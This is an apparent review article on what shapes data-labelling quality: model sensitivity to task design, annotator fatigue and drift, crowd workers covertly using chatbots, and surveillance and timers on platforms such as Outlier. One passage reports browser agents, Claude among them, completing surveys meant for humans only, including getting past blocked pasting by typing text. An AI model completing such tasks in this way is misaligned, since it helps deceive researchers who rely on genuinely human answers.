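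The effects of design are hard to predict. Presenting tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, but it raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Asking models to state their confidence raised the offensive language rate by 2.3 points and lowered the hate speech rate by one. A developer can't use that stated confidence to find the unstable labels. That confidence reflected how consistently a model repeated itself much better than how well it agreed with people, and it fell when the same tweets came in batches.

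In the closest comparison available, people's labels varied somewhat less with the design than models' labels did. Across the five layouts that Kern and colleagues tested on people, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the share labelled hate speech 2.7. For models, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1 across the six designs that did not ask for confidence. The designs were not the same for people and models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Reiter and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, and models released since may be less sensitive. Their results may not apply to tasks with clearer answers than hate speech.

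Putting both questions together reduced the offensive language rate by about six points among people but raised it by nearly three among the models. On Kern and colleagues' single screen, people could tick as many boxes as they wished, which made it easy to do less, whereas the models had to return both labels. A developer therefore can't test a layout on people and assume that a model will respond the same way.

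The models changed their labels with the design of the task even though no answer saved them any work, so a difference between two layouts does not by itself show that human labellers were avoiding effort. The evidence for motivated misreporting is stronger where labels shift towards whichever answer ends the task, as they did in 2022, and where the difference shrinks once no answer does so.

Developers may find a model's errors harder to notice than those of a tired workforce. In a set of 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives the share of offensive tweets a margin of about 1.5 points either way. Reiter and colleagues calculate that the margin grows to 12.8 points when the choice of model and design is included. Running the same model again would not reveal this added uncertainty, because it would mostly repeat the same labels. The researchers recommend trying at least two reasonable designs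 on the same items, and repeating the test for each model under consideration.

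## Work logs: fatigue, habit and the use of AI tools

A labelling project can last for months, far longer than the experiments described so far. Work logs cover these longer periods, but they can show that labels changed without showing why. Two studies of work logs reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether labels get worse over time.

### Workers who stayed for months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers who had helped build Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some workers described parts of a photograph in short phrases, some wrote questions and answers about it, and some checked other workers' questions and answers. The busiest 1% of those writing descriptions each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

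The researchers looked at everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which takes five to seven hours, and compared their accuracy when they started with their accuracy just before they stopped for good.

| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
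| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hata and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of 1.5%, slightly more than any change in the table. Individual workers changed by about three points on average, some up and some down.

Accuracy here meant matching a majority vote of other workers, so a decline that everyone shared could have gone unnoticed. Two checks make this unlikely. The researchers judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2% of them. Six months later, new workers voted again on 15,000 items and reached the same decision 99.3% of the time.

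The workers' writing did become more formulaic. Hata and colleagues found that the share of distinct two-word sequences in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of the workers writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions settled into sentences so general that they would fit almost any photograph. Because the sentences were true, they did not lower the workers' accuracy scores. The ESP game had the same problem when players labelled a heron "bird". Workers who are tested only on accuracy have a reason to keep using a phrase that always passes.

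Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers do just enough to pass, as the theory of bonuses predicts. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to versions of a checking task that rejected work when a worker's score on recent hidden tests fell below either 70% or 96%. Half the workers could see their score and the pass mark. The four groups averaged between 93.3% and 95.2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Even workers who knew they needed only 70% averaged almost 94%.

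This counts against the theory, though the test questions were very easy. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a photograph of a woman in a white dress. A worker can get that right at a glance, so paying less attention would save her almost no effort. The pass mark did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped after their score fell below it.

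### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a steep decline. They paid three undergraduates to label Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. All three were native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. After training on 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May, and the software hid each student's labels from the other two.

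The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which has this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is, because versions differ in how they estimate chance agreement. This project used Randolph's version, which treats every label as equally likely, so with five labels two people would agree on 20% of tweets by chance. If they actually agree on 68%, kappa is (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60. Other common versions estimate chance agreement from how often people use each label. About 85% of the project's final labels were negative or neutral, so those versions would put chance agreement near 38% and lower the overall kappa from 0.76 to about 0.68.

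The students' kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average pair of students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Kappa fell most between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

The students also became more likely to give several tweets in a row the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mainly because of two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", or labelling without much thought.

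However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. Suppose a student considers every tweet separately and calls 60% of them neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive. If the tweets come in random order, her runs will average 1.85 tweets. The longer runs could therefore mean that two students had begun to favour one label, or that the later batches contained more tweets of one kind. Shuffling each student's labels and measuring the runs again would help distinguish these explanations from autopilot.

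Working faster did not seem to reduce agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the students spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed on as on the others. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off, so a manager looking for people who worked too fast would have missed the decline.

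### Labels given within a minute of each other

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| One minute to an hour | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

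They suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and a similar understanding of borderline cases. They attribute the longer gaps to the university calendar, as the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of a quarter and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. They recommend that all labellers finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in live sessions.

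The calendar may well explain why the gaps grew, but not why a gap should matter. How one student reads a tweet can't depend on when another student will read it, so the gap must be a proxy for something else.

The students may sometimes have worked side by side. All three labelled each of 901 tweets within a minute of one another, which is hard to do without waiting for each other. At ten seconds a tweet, two people who start together but differ in speed by 10% will be a minute apart after 60 tweets. People who sit together can also talk, even if the software hides their labels. Pairs of students agreed on about 98% of these tweets, although they often disagreed on other tweets about what was negative and what was neutral. Working together would also explain why kappa drops abruptly from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute, and is then the same for gaps of a few minutes and gaps of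 several hours.

The paper describes the students as working independently, but we can't tell from a log whether they talked. If they did, the early batches overstate how much they agreed, and part of the decline came from their starting to work alone. The later labels would then be a better record of what each student thought. Live sessions would raise kappa again, but that might be because the students were talking again.

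The effect of the time gap is also hard to separate from the effect of the batch. Labels on the same tweet were less than a day apart on average in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. Anything else that changed between March and May, such as the students' workload, their standards or the tweets themselves, would make agreement look worse at longer gaps. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would help separate the two.

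Abdulmumin and colleagues show that neither a tweet's length nor software's confidence that it was in Setswana predicted agreement between annotators. They conclude that the tweets did not cause the disagreement, and that relabelling them on a better schedule would probably produce much higher agreement. But neither measure captures irony or indirect criticism, which they say make it hard to tell negative tweets from neutral ones.

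An experiment could test the scheduling advice. Researchers would randomly assign tweets to labellers working together in one room, at the same time in separate rooms, or a week apart. If shared energy and context produce the agreement, the first two conditions should give similar results, but if conversation produces it, only the first should come close to 0.98.

### Why the two studies differ

Hata and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that mostly had a factual answer, while Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement on matters of interpretation. In a group of three, one person can lower average agreement a great deal. Suppose all pairs agree on 94% of tweets until one student's labelling changes and she agrees with each of the others on only 55%. Average agreement falls to 68%, which is the entire decline in the Setswana project. The majority label would hardly change, because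 the other two students still agree on 94% of tweets. Two students showed longer runs, so the change probably wasn't confined to one person. A separate kappa for each pair would show how evenly the students shared it.

The Mechanical Turk workers could also leave whenever they liked. Only about a quarter of those who wrote descriptions completed 100 tasks, compared with 5% or 6% of those who did the other two jobs. People who got tired of the work, or were bad at it, had mostly left before the comparison began. Workers also needed an approval rating of at least 95% to start. This selection does little harm to the quality of the dataset, because the workers who stayed produced between 66% and 95% of the material, depending on the task. But it means the study can't show whether an average person would keep working as well over months of labelling.

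The students, however, had agreed to label the whole set and had to fit it around their exams. Hata and colleagues contrast the freedom of crowd work with the long compulsory shifts of US Air Force crews, whose performance kept getting worse as the shifts went on. Many commercial labellers probably fall in between. They can log off, but those who rely on a platform to pay their bills can't do so every time they feel tired.

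### Tiredness, boredom, practice and drift

Labels can change over time for several reasons, which need different remedies. A tired labeller can't concentrate as well as she could that morning, but she recovers with rest. A bored labeller could concentrate but no longer wants to, so a change of task may help her as much as a break. Practice makes people faster, and they keep most of that speed after a holiday. Drift is a gradual change in where a labeller draws the line, for example between an angry joke and a threat, and rest does not reverse it.

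Practice effects are the easiest to find. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite earlier studies which found that labels became more reliable towards the end of a session and that the time per item fell quickly, then levelled off. In their own analysis, they left out the tweets that the most prolific labellers did last, to avoid fatigue effects. That is reasonable in a study of learning, but it means their results don't show how long the benefit of practice lasts.

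In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for manipulation in dialogues aimed at adolescents. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch. They took 6.6 minutes per text the first time and 5.9 the second. Psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of the manipulation the second time (3.3 per text, up from 2.3), while adolescents, parents and teachers listed about as many as before. Agreement on which manipulation techniques the dialogues contained hardly changed.

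Four weeks of work had evidently not tired the experts. They may have become better at the task, as Markiewicz and colleagues suggest, but they had also seen the 30 texts before and attended a question-and-answer session after the first round. The texts had no answer key, so a longer list of consequences was not necessarily a better one. Some experts may have written longer lists because they thought the researchers wanted them.

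Evidence on boredom is weaker. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), by Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner, reports an experiment in which workers marked the centres of cells in images. The researchers told some of them that the work had a meaningful purpose. This raised the share of cells marked precisely by 3.9% among Americans, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, but had no effect among Indian workers. The researchers could measure quality only for people who chose to do the job, and knowing its purpose may have affected that choice.

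There is little direct evidence on how rest affects labelling. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how long a break they needed after continuous work, recovered only partly and performed worse when they resumed. This suggests that telling labellers to stop when they feel tired may not be enough. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) proposes software that assigns items to labellers according to their mood and fatigue, and reports fewer errors in a simulation. Mortágua programmed fatigue to reduce the simulated labellers' performance by 2% or 4%, so the results show that the software can reduce errors when fatigue has such an effect, but not whether fatigue affects real labellers this way.

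The best way to detect drift is to have people label old items again. Labellers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared pairs of texts on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, so people can be quite stable even on a subjective task.

The annotators of *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) were much less consistent with themselves. They scored texts for subjectivity, and on the texts chosen for a second round, their first scores had correlated with each other's at 0.24 or less. When two of them scored these texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.68. Each person's new scores matched the other's new scores better than her own old ones. The two seem to have moved towards a common standard. But part of the change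 is an artefact of how the texts were selected. Many were in the second round because their first scores had been far apart, and some of those scores were probably slips that were unlikely to recur.

A project could include in every batch a few items that the labeller has already labelled, as Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend. If she labels them differently this time, and still does after a rest, drift is a better explanation than tiredness.

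### Labellers who use language models

A labeller can also save effort by having a chatbot do the work. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar for each summary of a medical abstract (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones. It classed 15 of the workers' 46 summaries (33%) as machine-written on a strict setting and 21 (46%) on a looser one.

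Keystroke records, which the classifier had not used, supported its results. Workers had pasted text into all 15 summaries that it flagged on the strict setting, and it classified all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because many workers had copied phrases from the original abstract, but most of the flagged summaries overlapped very little with the abstract.

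A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 Prolific workers had used a language model for the same task. They then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task with different combinations of requests and obstacles. By the classifier's estimate, 27.6% of summaries were machine-written when there were no requests or obstacles. This fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked people not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image so that they could not copy it. Asking them to write "in your own words" made little difference.

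Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a language model did not work well. The strongest evidence, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's website, identified 31 workers who had, but only 11 of them admitted it. Blocking copy and paste also makes chatbot use harder for researchers to detect, because pasting is one of the best signs of it.

The machine-written summaries kept more of the important terms than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), but they were also much more alike. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those written after the direct request kept 6.2% fewer of the terms. This may be because the request led some people who would otherwise have used a chatbot to write hasty summaries themselves, rather than because it made careful people's work worse.

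More recent estimates depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. Based on pasting and participants' own admissions, they suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or been the same person. The Prolific figure does not show that the habit has declined there since 2023, because giving a few opinions about drones takes less effort than writing a medical summary. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language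 models for open-ended questions.

Xu and Malkin tried two deterrents. When they asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, a change small enough to be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced the use of language models, to perhaps 30%. But nearly 30% of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

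Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about the same problem. Of 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed text from language models. Nearly two-thirds of these mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign of it. The people Xu and Malkin suspected, however, were if anything slower than the others, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six. Six of the 44 researchers had kept suspect answers in their data without marking them. Nine of the 155 people who took the survey admitted to using AI to fill in parts of it.

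Browser agents, which can fill in a web page on their own, may make AI use harder to block and detect. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three of them on a survey that asked for human answers only. Claude and Gemini refused every time, while Perplexity finished 7 of 30 attempts. On the version that blocked pasting, Claude finished 18 of 30, because it enters text without pasting.

All these estimates concern written answers. A preference label is usually a single click, which leaves no text for a classifier to examine, and none of these studies measured how often labellers ask a chatbot which answer to choose. If many of them do, their labels will shift in the same direction, because most people use one of a few popular models.

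*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) suggests how far labels could move when people use AI openly. In the experiment, some people labelled texts on their own and others saw suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against each set of labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The same model scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, because the people who saw its suggestions had moved towards its answers. A developer whose labellers secretly consulted a chatbot could see the same improvement without knowing why.

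*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect copying from a language model in labels that consist only of clicks. The company first has a language model label the items. It then takes the items that the model labelled the same way and compares how often two people agree on the same item with how often one person's label on one item matches the other person's label on a different item.

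Suppose the model has labelled every message in a set harmful, while people who read the messages find 70% of them harmful and agree with each other on 80%. Two readers' labels on different messages would match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so the readers score 80 − 58 = 22 points. Two people who copy the model label every message harmful. Their labels match 100% of the time on both the same message and different messages, so they score zero.

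The score performed well in tests on two sets of subjective labels, though Zhang and colleagues had to simulate the cheating labellers. It works best if the company can guess which model people are using. It also assumes that a labeller either judges an item herself or hands it over entirely to a chatbot, so someone who reads both answers, can't decide and lets the chatbot choose is much harder to catch.

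## What workers and audits report about labelling platforms

Labellers have to be asked what they were worried about while working, because work logs don't record it. Unions, journalists and academics have collected accounts from more than 200 data workers, and engineers have examined the software that one large platform runs while people work. These sources describe working conditions in detail but rarely measure labels, so the effect of those conditions on labels mostly has to be inferred.

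Many of the accounts come from Outlier, a platform where people write prompts for chatbots and rank or correct the answers. The American company Scale AI runs it and classifies the workers as independent contractors. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the Vienna privacy group noyb says there are more than 900,000 of these workers and names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's customers.

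### What Outlier records

On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of individual Outlier workers under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that noyb accuses Scale of putting trackers on workers' devices, subjecting workers to repeated biometric identity checks, and failing to answer their requests for their own data.

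The technical claims come from an investigation by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective of engineers. They published their report on 15 October. According to IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), the two groups interviewed 35 workers in Europe and identified 16 programs that Outlier used to monitor people. The complaints mention up to 19 trackers.

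Some of these trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Reuters' account of the complaints, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Software of this kind usually saves the contents of the page and a timed list of everything that happens on it, then redraws the page and replays the pointer's movements, rather than filming the screen. A replay of a preference task could show whether the labeller scrolled to the end of both answers and whether she changed her mind before making a final choice.

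Ghostery's *outlier.ai*, an independent list of trackers on Outlier's website, shows FullStory, a company that sells session-replay software, in about half of its observations. Facebook and TikTok appear about as often. The list is only partial evidence that workers are monitored, because it doesn't separate the pages where people work from those that advertise the work.

In *AI Workers' rights litigation*, Le Bonniec and Casilli describe the DiPLab investigation as a project of interviews, technical tests and legal analysis designed to lead to lawsuits. That aim may have influenced which workers the researchers found and which of their experiences received attention. It is less of a concern for the findings about trackers, because another engineer with an Outlier account could check them by recording the same network traffic.

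Scale told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) relays a fuller reply to Reuters, in which the company said that monitoring and identity checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and keep payments accurate. It also said that contributors switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. No regulator had found wrongdoing by 3 November 2026, and no decision appears to have followed since.

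Scale confirms in a notice of August 2026 that it monitors some screens. On monitored projects, its tool takes an image of the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other tabs and personal messages. Scale normally deletes them after seven days, and says the tool can't capture webcam footage or keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. An automated detection can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases after a single image.

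Scale stresses consent in its public reply, but the notice gives the company's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for screen monitoring. Contributors may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid sessions on that project.

These tools can lead a labeller to act for an audience only if she knows about them. A tool that she has to switch on, and that can cost her a day's pay, might have that effect. Its main purpose is to catch cheating, so she may try not to look like a cheat. If she is checking a drug dose in a chatbot's answer, she might judge it from memory rather than open an unfamiliar medical website that the detector could flag. Almog's participants rejected good AI suggestions for the sake of appearances, but the published accounts of Outlier do not establish that labellers avoid useful websites for a similar reason.

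Tracking could also affect labels by influencing how work is assigned. IrpiMedia reports that an automated system assigns Outlier's tasks using data on workers' performance and behaviour, and noyb has asked regulators to examine how this works. A labeller who believes the system penalises hesitation has a reason to decide quickly on a close pair, even if she is wrong.

The identity checks are less likely to affect how workers judge a chatbot's answers. Workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona, which, according to the complaints, repeats the checks without explanation. The checks do serve a purpose for the data, however. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. These platforms base pay on local wages, so a European account is valuable to someone in a poorer country. A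 developer paying for the judgements of French speakers in France may therefore get those of people elsewhere.

### Timers and the race for tasks

Workers complain about time more consistently than about tracking. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two journalists interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's workers described an on-screen timer that they had to pause even to go to the toilet. When the time for a task ran out, they could abandon it or continue at a lower rate. If they also used up the overtime, some projects paid them nothing for the task. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one, could not find the other, and faced losing all the pay for the work.

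The Outlier workers whom DiPLab interviewed usually had about 20 minutes for a task, and said that their pay was halved if they went over. The effect depends on which pay is halved. Suppose a labeller who earns $25 an hour, or about $8.30 for 20 minutes, reaches the limit but needs five more minutes to check a dose. If the lower rate applies only to the overtime, she earns about $1 for the check instead of the $2 she could earn by starting another task. If running over halves her pay for the whole task, she loses about $4 as soon as she passes the limit, so almost anyone would submit whatever answer she had at 19 minutes.

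Workers rush because of competition for tasks as well as the timer. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and whoever clicks on a task first gets it. Workers don't know when the next batch will come, and they aren't paid for waiting. A former Outlier worker, whom IrpiMedia calls Clara, said she finished each task as fast as she could because other people would otherwise take the remaining ones. Other workers told AlgorithmWatch that some people stayed up all night to catch new tasks, so people who are short of sleep probably do some of the work.

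When a batch is nearly gone and no other task is available, a labeller who earns an hourly rate up to a time limit has a reason to use all the time she is allowed. If haste comes from competition, people should therefore slow down as a batch runs out, even though the timer stays the same. A platform could check its logs for this slowdown.

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity found similar pressure in the United States. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, they surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so its percentages are a poor guide to the whole workforce. But the respondents worked for 28 vendors, so their complaints are unlikely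 to reflect one bad manager.

About 69% of the workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of this group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping is honest, but it changes who labels the hard items. If careful workers pass on a long medical answer, someone who is willing to guess may end up labelling it.

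Several workers described tasks that they could not have done properly in the time. Their examples suggest which way the errors would lean:

- A worker at the vendor Telus had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, though the video might last three hours. Someone who watches five minutes of it has about a 3% chance of seeing a violation that occurs at one random moment. If she passes every video in which she sees nothing wrong, nearly all her mistakes will be violations that she missed.
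- A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read a response as long as an essay, grade it and write feedback. Reading 1,000 words takes most people about four minutes. The quickest grade to defend is one based on something visible near the top, such as a spelling mistake or a missing heading.
- The same person had two hours to make a chatbot misbehave, and earned nothing without succeeding. As the deadline approached, a worker would have a growing reason to count a doubtful answer as a failure, or to reuse a trick that had worked before.

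The last case resembles paying people per box in the planet-hunting experiment. In all three examples, labellers under the same time limit would tend to make the same kind of mistake. But the Setswana project suggests that speed does not always make labels worse.

### Standards that workers have to guess

Half of the respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey called their employer's standards for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear. The survey also found that 31% of respondents had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work, apparently because of an automated flag, and returned only after a manager intervened.

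Outlier's secrecy about its clients makes it harder for workers to guess what a client wants. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that projects had code names, they mostly did not know who the client was, and the company forbade them to discuss their suspicions. A labeller who knew that a children's education company had ordered the work could infer that "helpful" meant patient and simple. Without that information, she has to rely on the examples in the guidelines and the reviewers who mark her work.

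Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge the work. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. The worker considered the projects subjective, although "they like to say it is objective". When workers appealed, managers often told them that it was "a numbers game" and that they should raise their average by doing more good tasks.

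Suppose an expert labeller has nineteen marks of 4 out of 5 and one unfair mark of 1, which gives her an average of 3.85. Ten more marks of 4 would raise it to 3.9. The safest way to get them is to choose answers that reviewers usually approve and avoid the kind of judgement that led to the 1. Her disputed answer also stays in the records as a mistake, so other workers, or a model, may learn from it that she was wrong.

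A worker at GlobalLogic, another vendor, said raters had to be 97% accurate under guidelines that did not cover many of the AI responses they rated. For those responses, accuracy can only mean agreeing with the reviewer, and the safest course is to imitate examples that reviewers have already approved.

Imitation seems to affect written work too. In *Behind the Face of AI*, a comic with a written introduction, Clara and B (2026) describe nearly a year of working for Outlier in France. They received real conversations between a chatbot and its users, and wrote the next reply as if they were the chatbot. The client used their replies as examples of what a qualified human would write, partly to make the model sound more human. But the rules kept changing and, they say, censored and standardised the personal style Outlier had hired them for.

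Workers also describe the risk that a reviewer will judge a reply "too good for a human being" and accuse its writer of using AI. Platforms have reason to be suspicious because many crowd workers use chatbots for written tasks. But the risk of being accused gives honest writers a reason to choose plainer words or leave in small mistakes. If enough of them did so, the model would learn from text written to prove that its author is human.

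Other workers see no connection between the quality of their work and how they are treated. One with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people lost their jobs at random, whether their work was good or bad. If taking care doesn't affect a labeller's pay or job, only pride or interest in the work can motivate her to do it. Some workers do have these motives. A GlobalLogic rater said she had enjoyed becoming skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy and tone, until the company moved her to unrelated tasks that changed every day.

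These stories make low-effort work plausible, but they don't show how common it is. An AI fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad or unusable work, and described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession. The figure is one person's impression, but it fits the wheelchair experiment by Laux and colleagues, in which complete rules improved accuracy far more than a bonus did. A developer who saw only the bad labels might wrongly conclude that the workers were lazy, and tighten the checks.

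### Tasks without training

The AWU-CWA and TechEquity report states that 87% of respondents "are regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained". This figure counts everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. Among respondents, 20% received such tasks several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. In total, 46% received them at least several times a week, which is still a large share.

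Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reports that Brazilians working for Meta through the vendor Appen checked facts about politics and severe floods without adequate training.

A labeller who doesn't know enough to judge an item can skip it, guess, or judge the parts she understands. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it changed the policy and encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

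Under the new policy, a rater with no medical training who compares two answers about painkillers can judge which is clearer and better organised, but not which gives the right dose. If she then has to record one overall preference, her opinion of the writing will be used to train the reward model as if it were an opinion of the whole answer. Labels from raters without medical training will therefore tend to favour fluent answers over correct ones. Google could reduce this bias by recording which parts each rater judged, or by using separate ratings for clarity and accuracy.

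A rater who can't tell which dose is right may prefer the clearer answer. She might make the same choice with nothing at stake, so this is not quite a performed response. It becomes one if she would normally say "I don't know" but chooses an answer because skipping would cost her money or make her look incompetent. The label is the same in both cases, but better pay or gentler monitoring would change only the performed response.

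### Connecting workers' accounts to their labels

What workers say is good evidence of the rules they face and the reasons they give for their choices, but weaker evidence of how often those reasons change an answer. People may not notice their own shortcuts, and someone who fears losing her platform account may not want to admit them, even anonymously. The published reports also overlap, since IrpiMedia, noyb and Reuters all draw on DiPLab's investigation, and the Clara in IrpiMedia's article may be the Clara who co-wrote the comic. Several articles repeating a complaint about Outlier's timer are therefore not independent confirmations of it.

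Workers can also get used to a practice and stop seeing it as a problem. The sociologist Milagros Miceli, who studies data work, told AlgorithmWatch that unpaid overruns were "super common" but that workers saw them as just how gig work operates. A survey question about wage theft might therefore miss these overruns. Questions about specific events, such as what happened the last time a task expired, should get better answers.

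Researchers could learn more from the records that platforms keep. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) used the GDPR to investigate outsourced data work in Africa, where local laws give workers little protection. People outside Europe can invoke the GDPR if their employer has a legal presence in the EU or their data pass through it. The same approach could work for labellers on Outlier, but noyb says Scale never answered the workers who asked for their data.

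With those records, a researcher could match each answer to the time left on the clock, the labeller's recent scores and any warning she had received. She could then ask other people to judge the same items without a time limit. Simply comparing hurried labels with unhurried ones would confuse time pressure with difficulty, because difficult items take longer and are more likely to reach the limit. A better test would use a project that raised its limit from 20 minutes to 30 while the tasks, workers and pay stayed the same. If labellers then chose the answer with the correct dose more often, the extra time would be the most likely reason.

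## Comparing commissioned data with records of ordinary behaviour

If pay, tests and fatigue change what labellers produce, a developer might do better to collect data from people doing ordinary tasks, such as filling in forms at work, typing questions into a search engine or complaining to a chatbot about a bad answer. These people are not paid to produce good training examples. But they may know they are being recorded, and what they do for their own purposes may not be what a model needs to learn.

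### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026, Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on the work computers of its US employees. It captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasionally screen contents. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), an internal announcement said that models were good at coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus.

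Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave staff another reason for recording them in May. Turner reports in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that he said models were learning "from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were, on average, significantly more intelligent than the people it could hire through contractors. If recordings of employees turn out to be better training data than contractors' demonstrations, that could be because of who was recorded rather than because they were doing their ordinary work.

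Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees could not opt out, and that Meta confirmed about 8,000 job cuts the same week. Some staff feared they were training their replacements. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that in May, flyers in several US offices called the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". More than 1,800 people signed a petition to scrap it.

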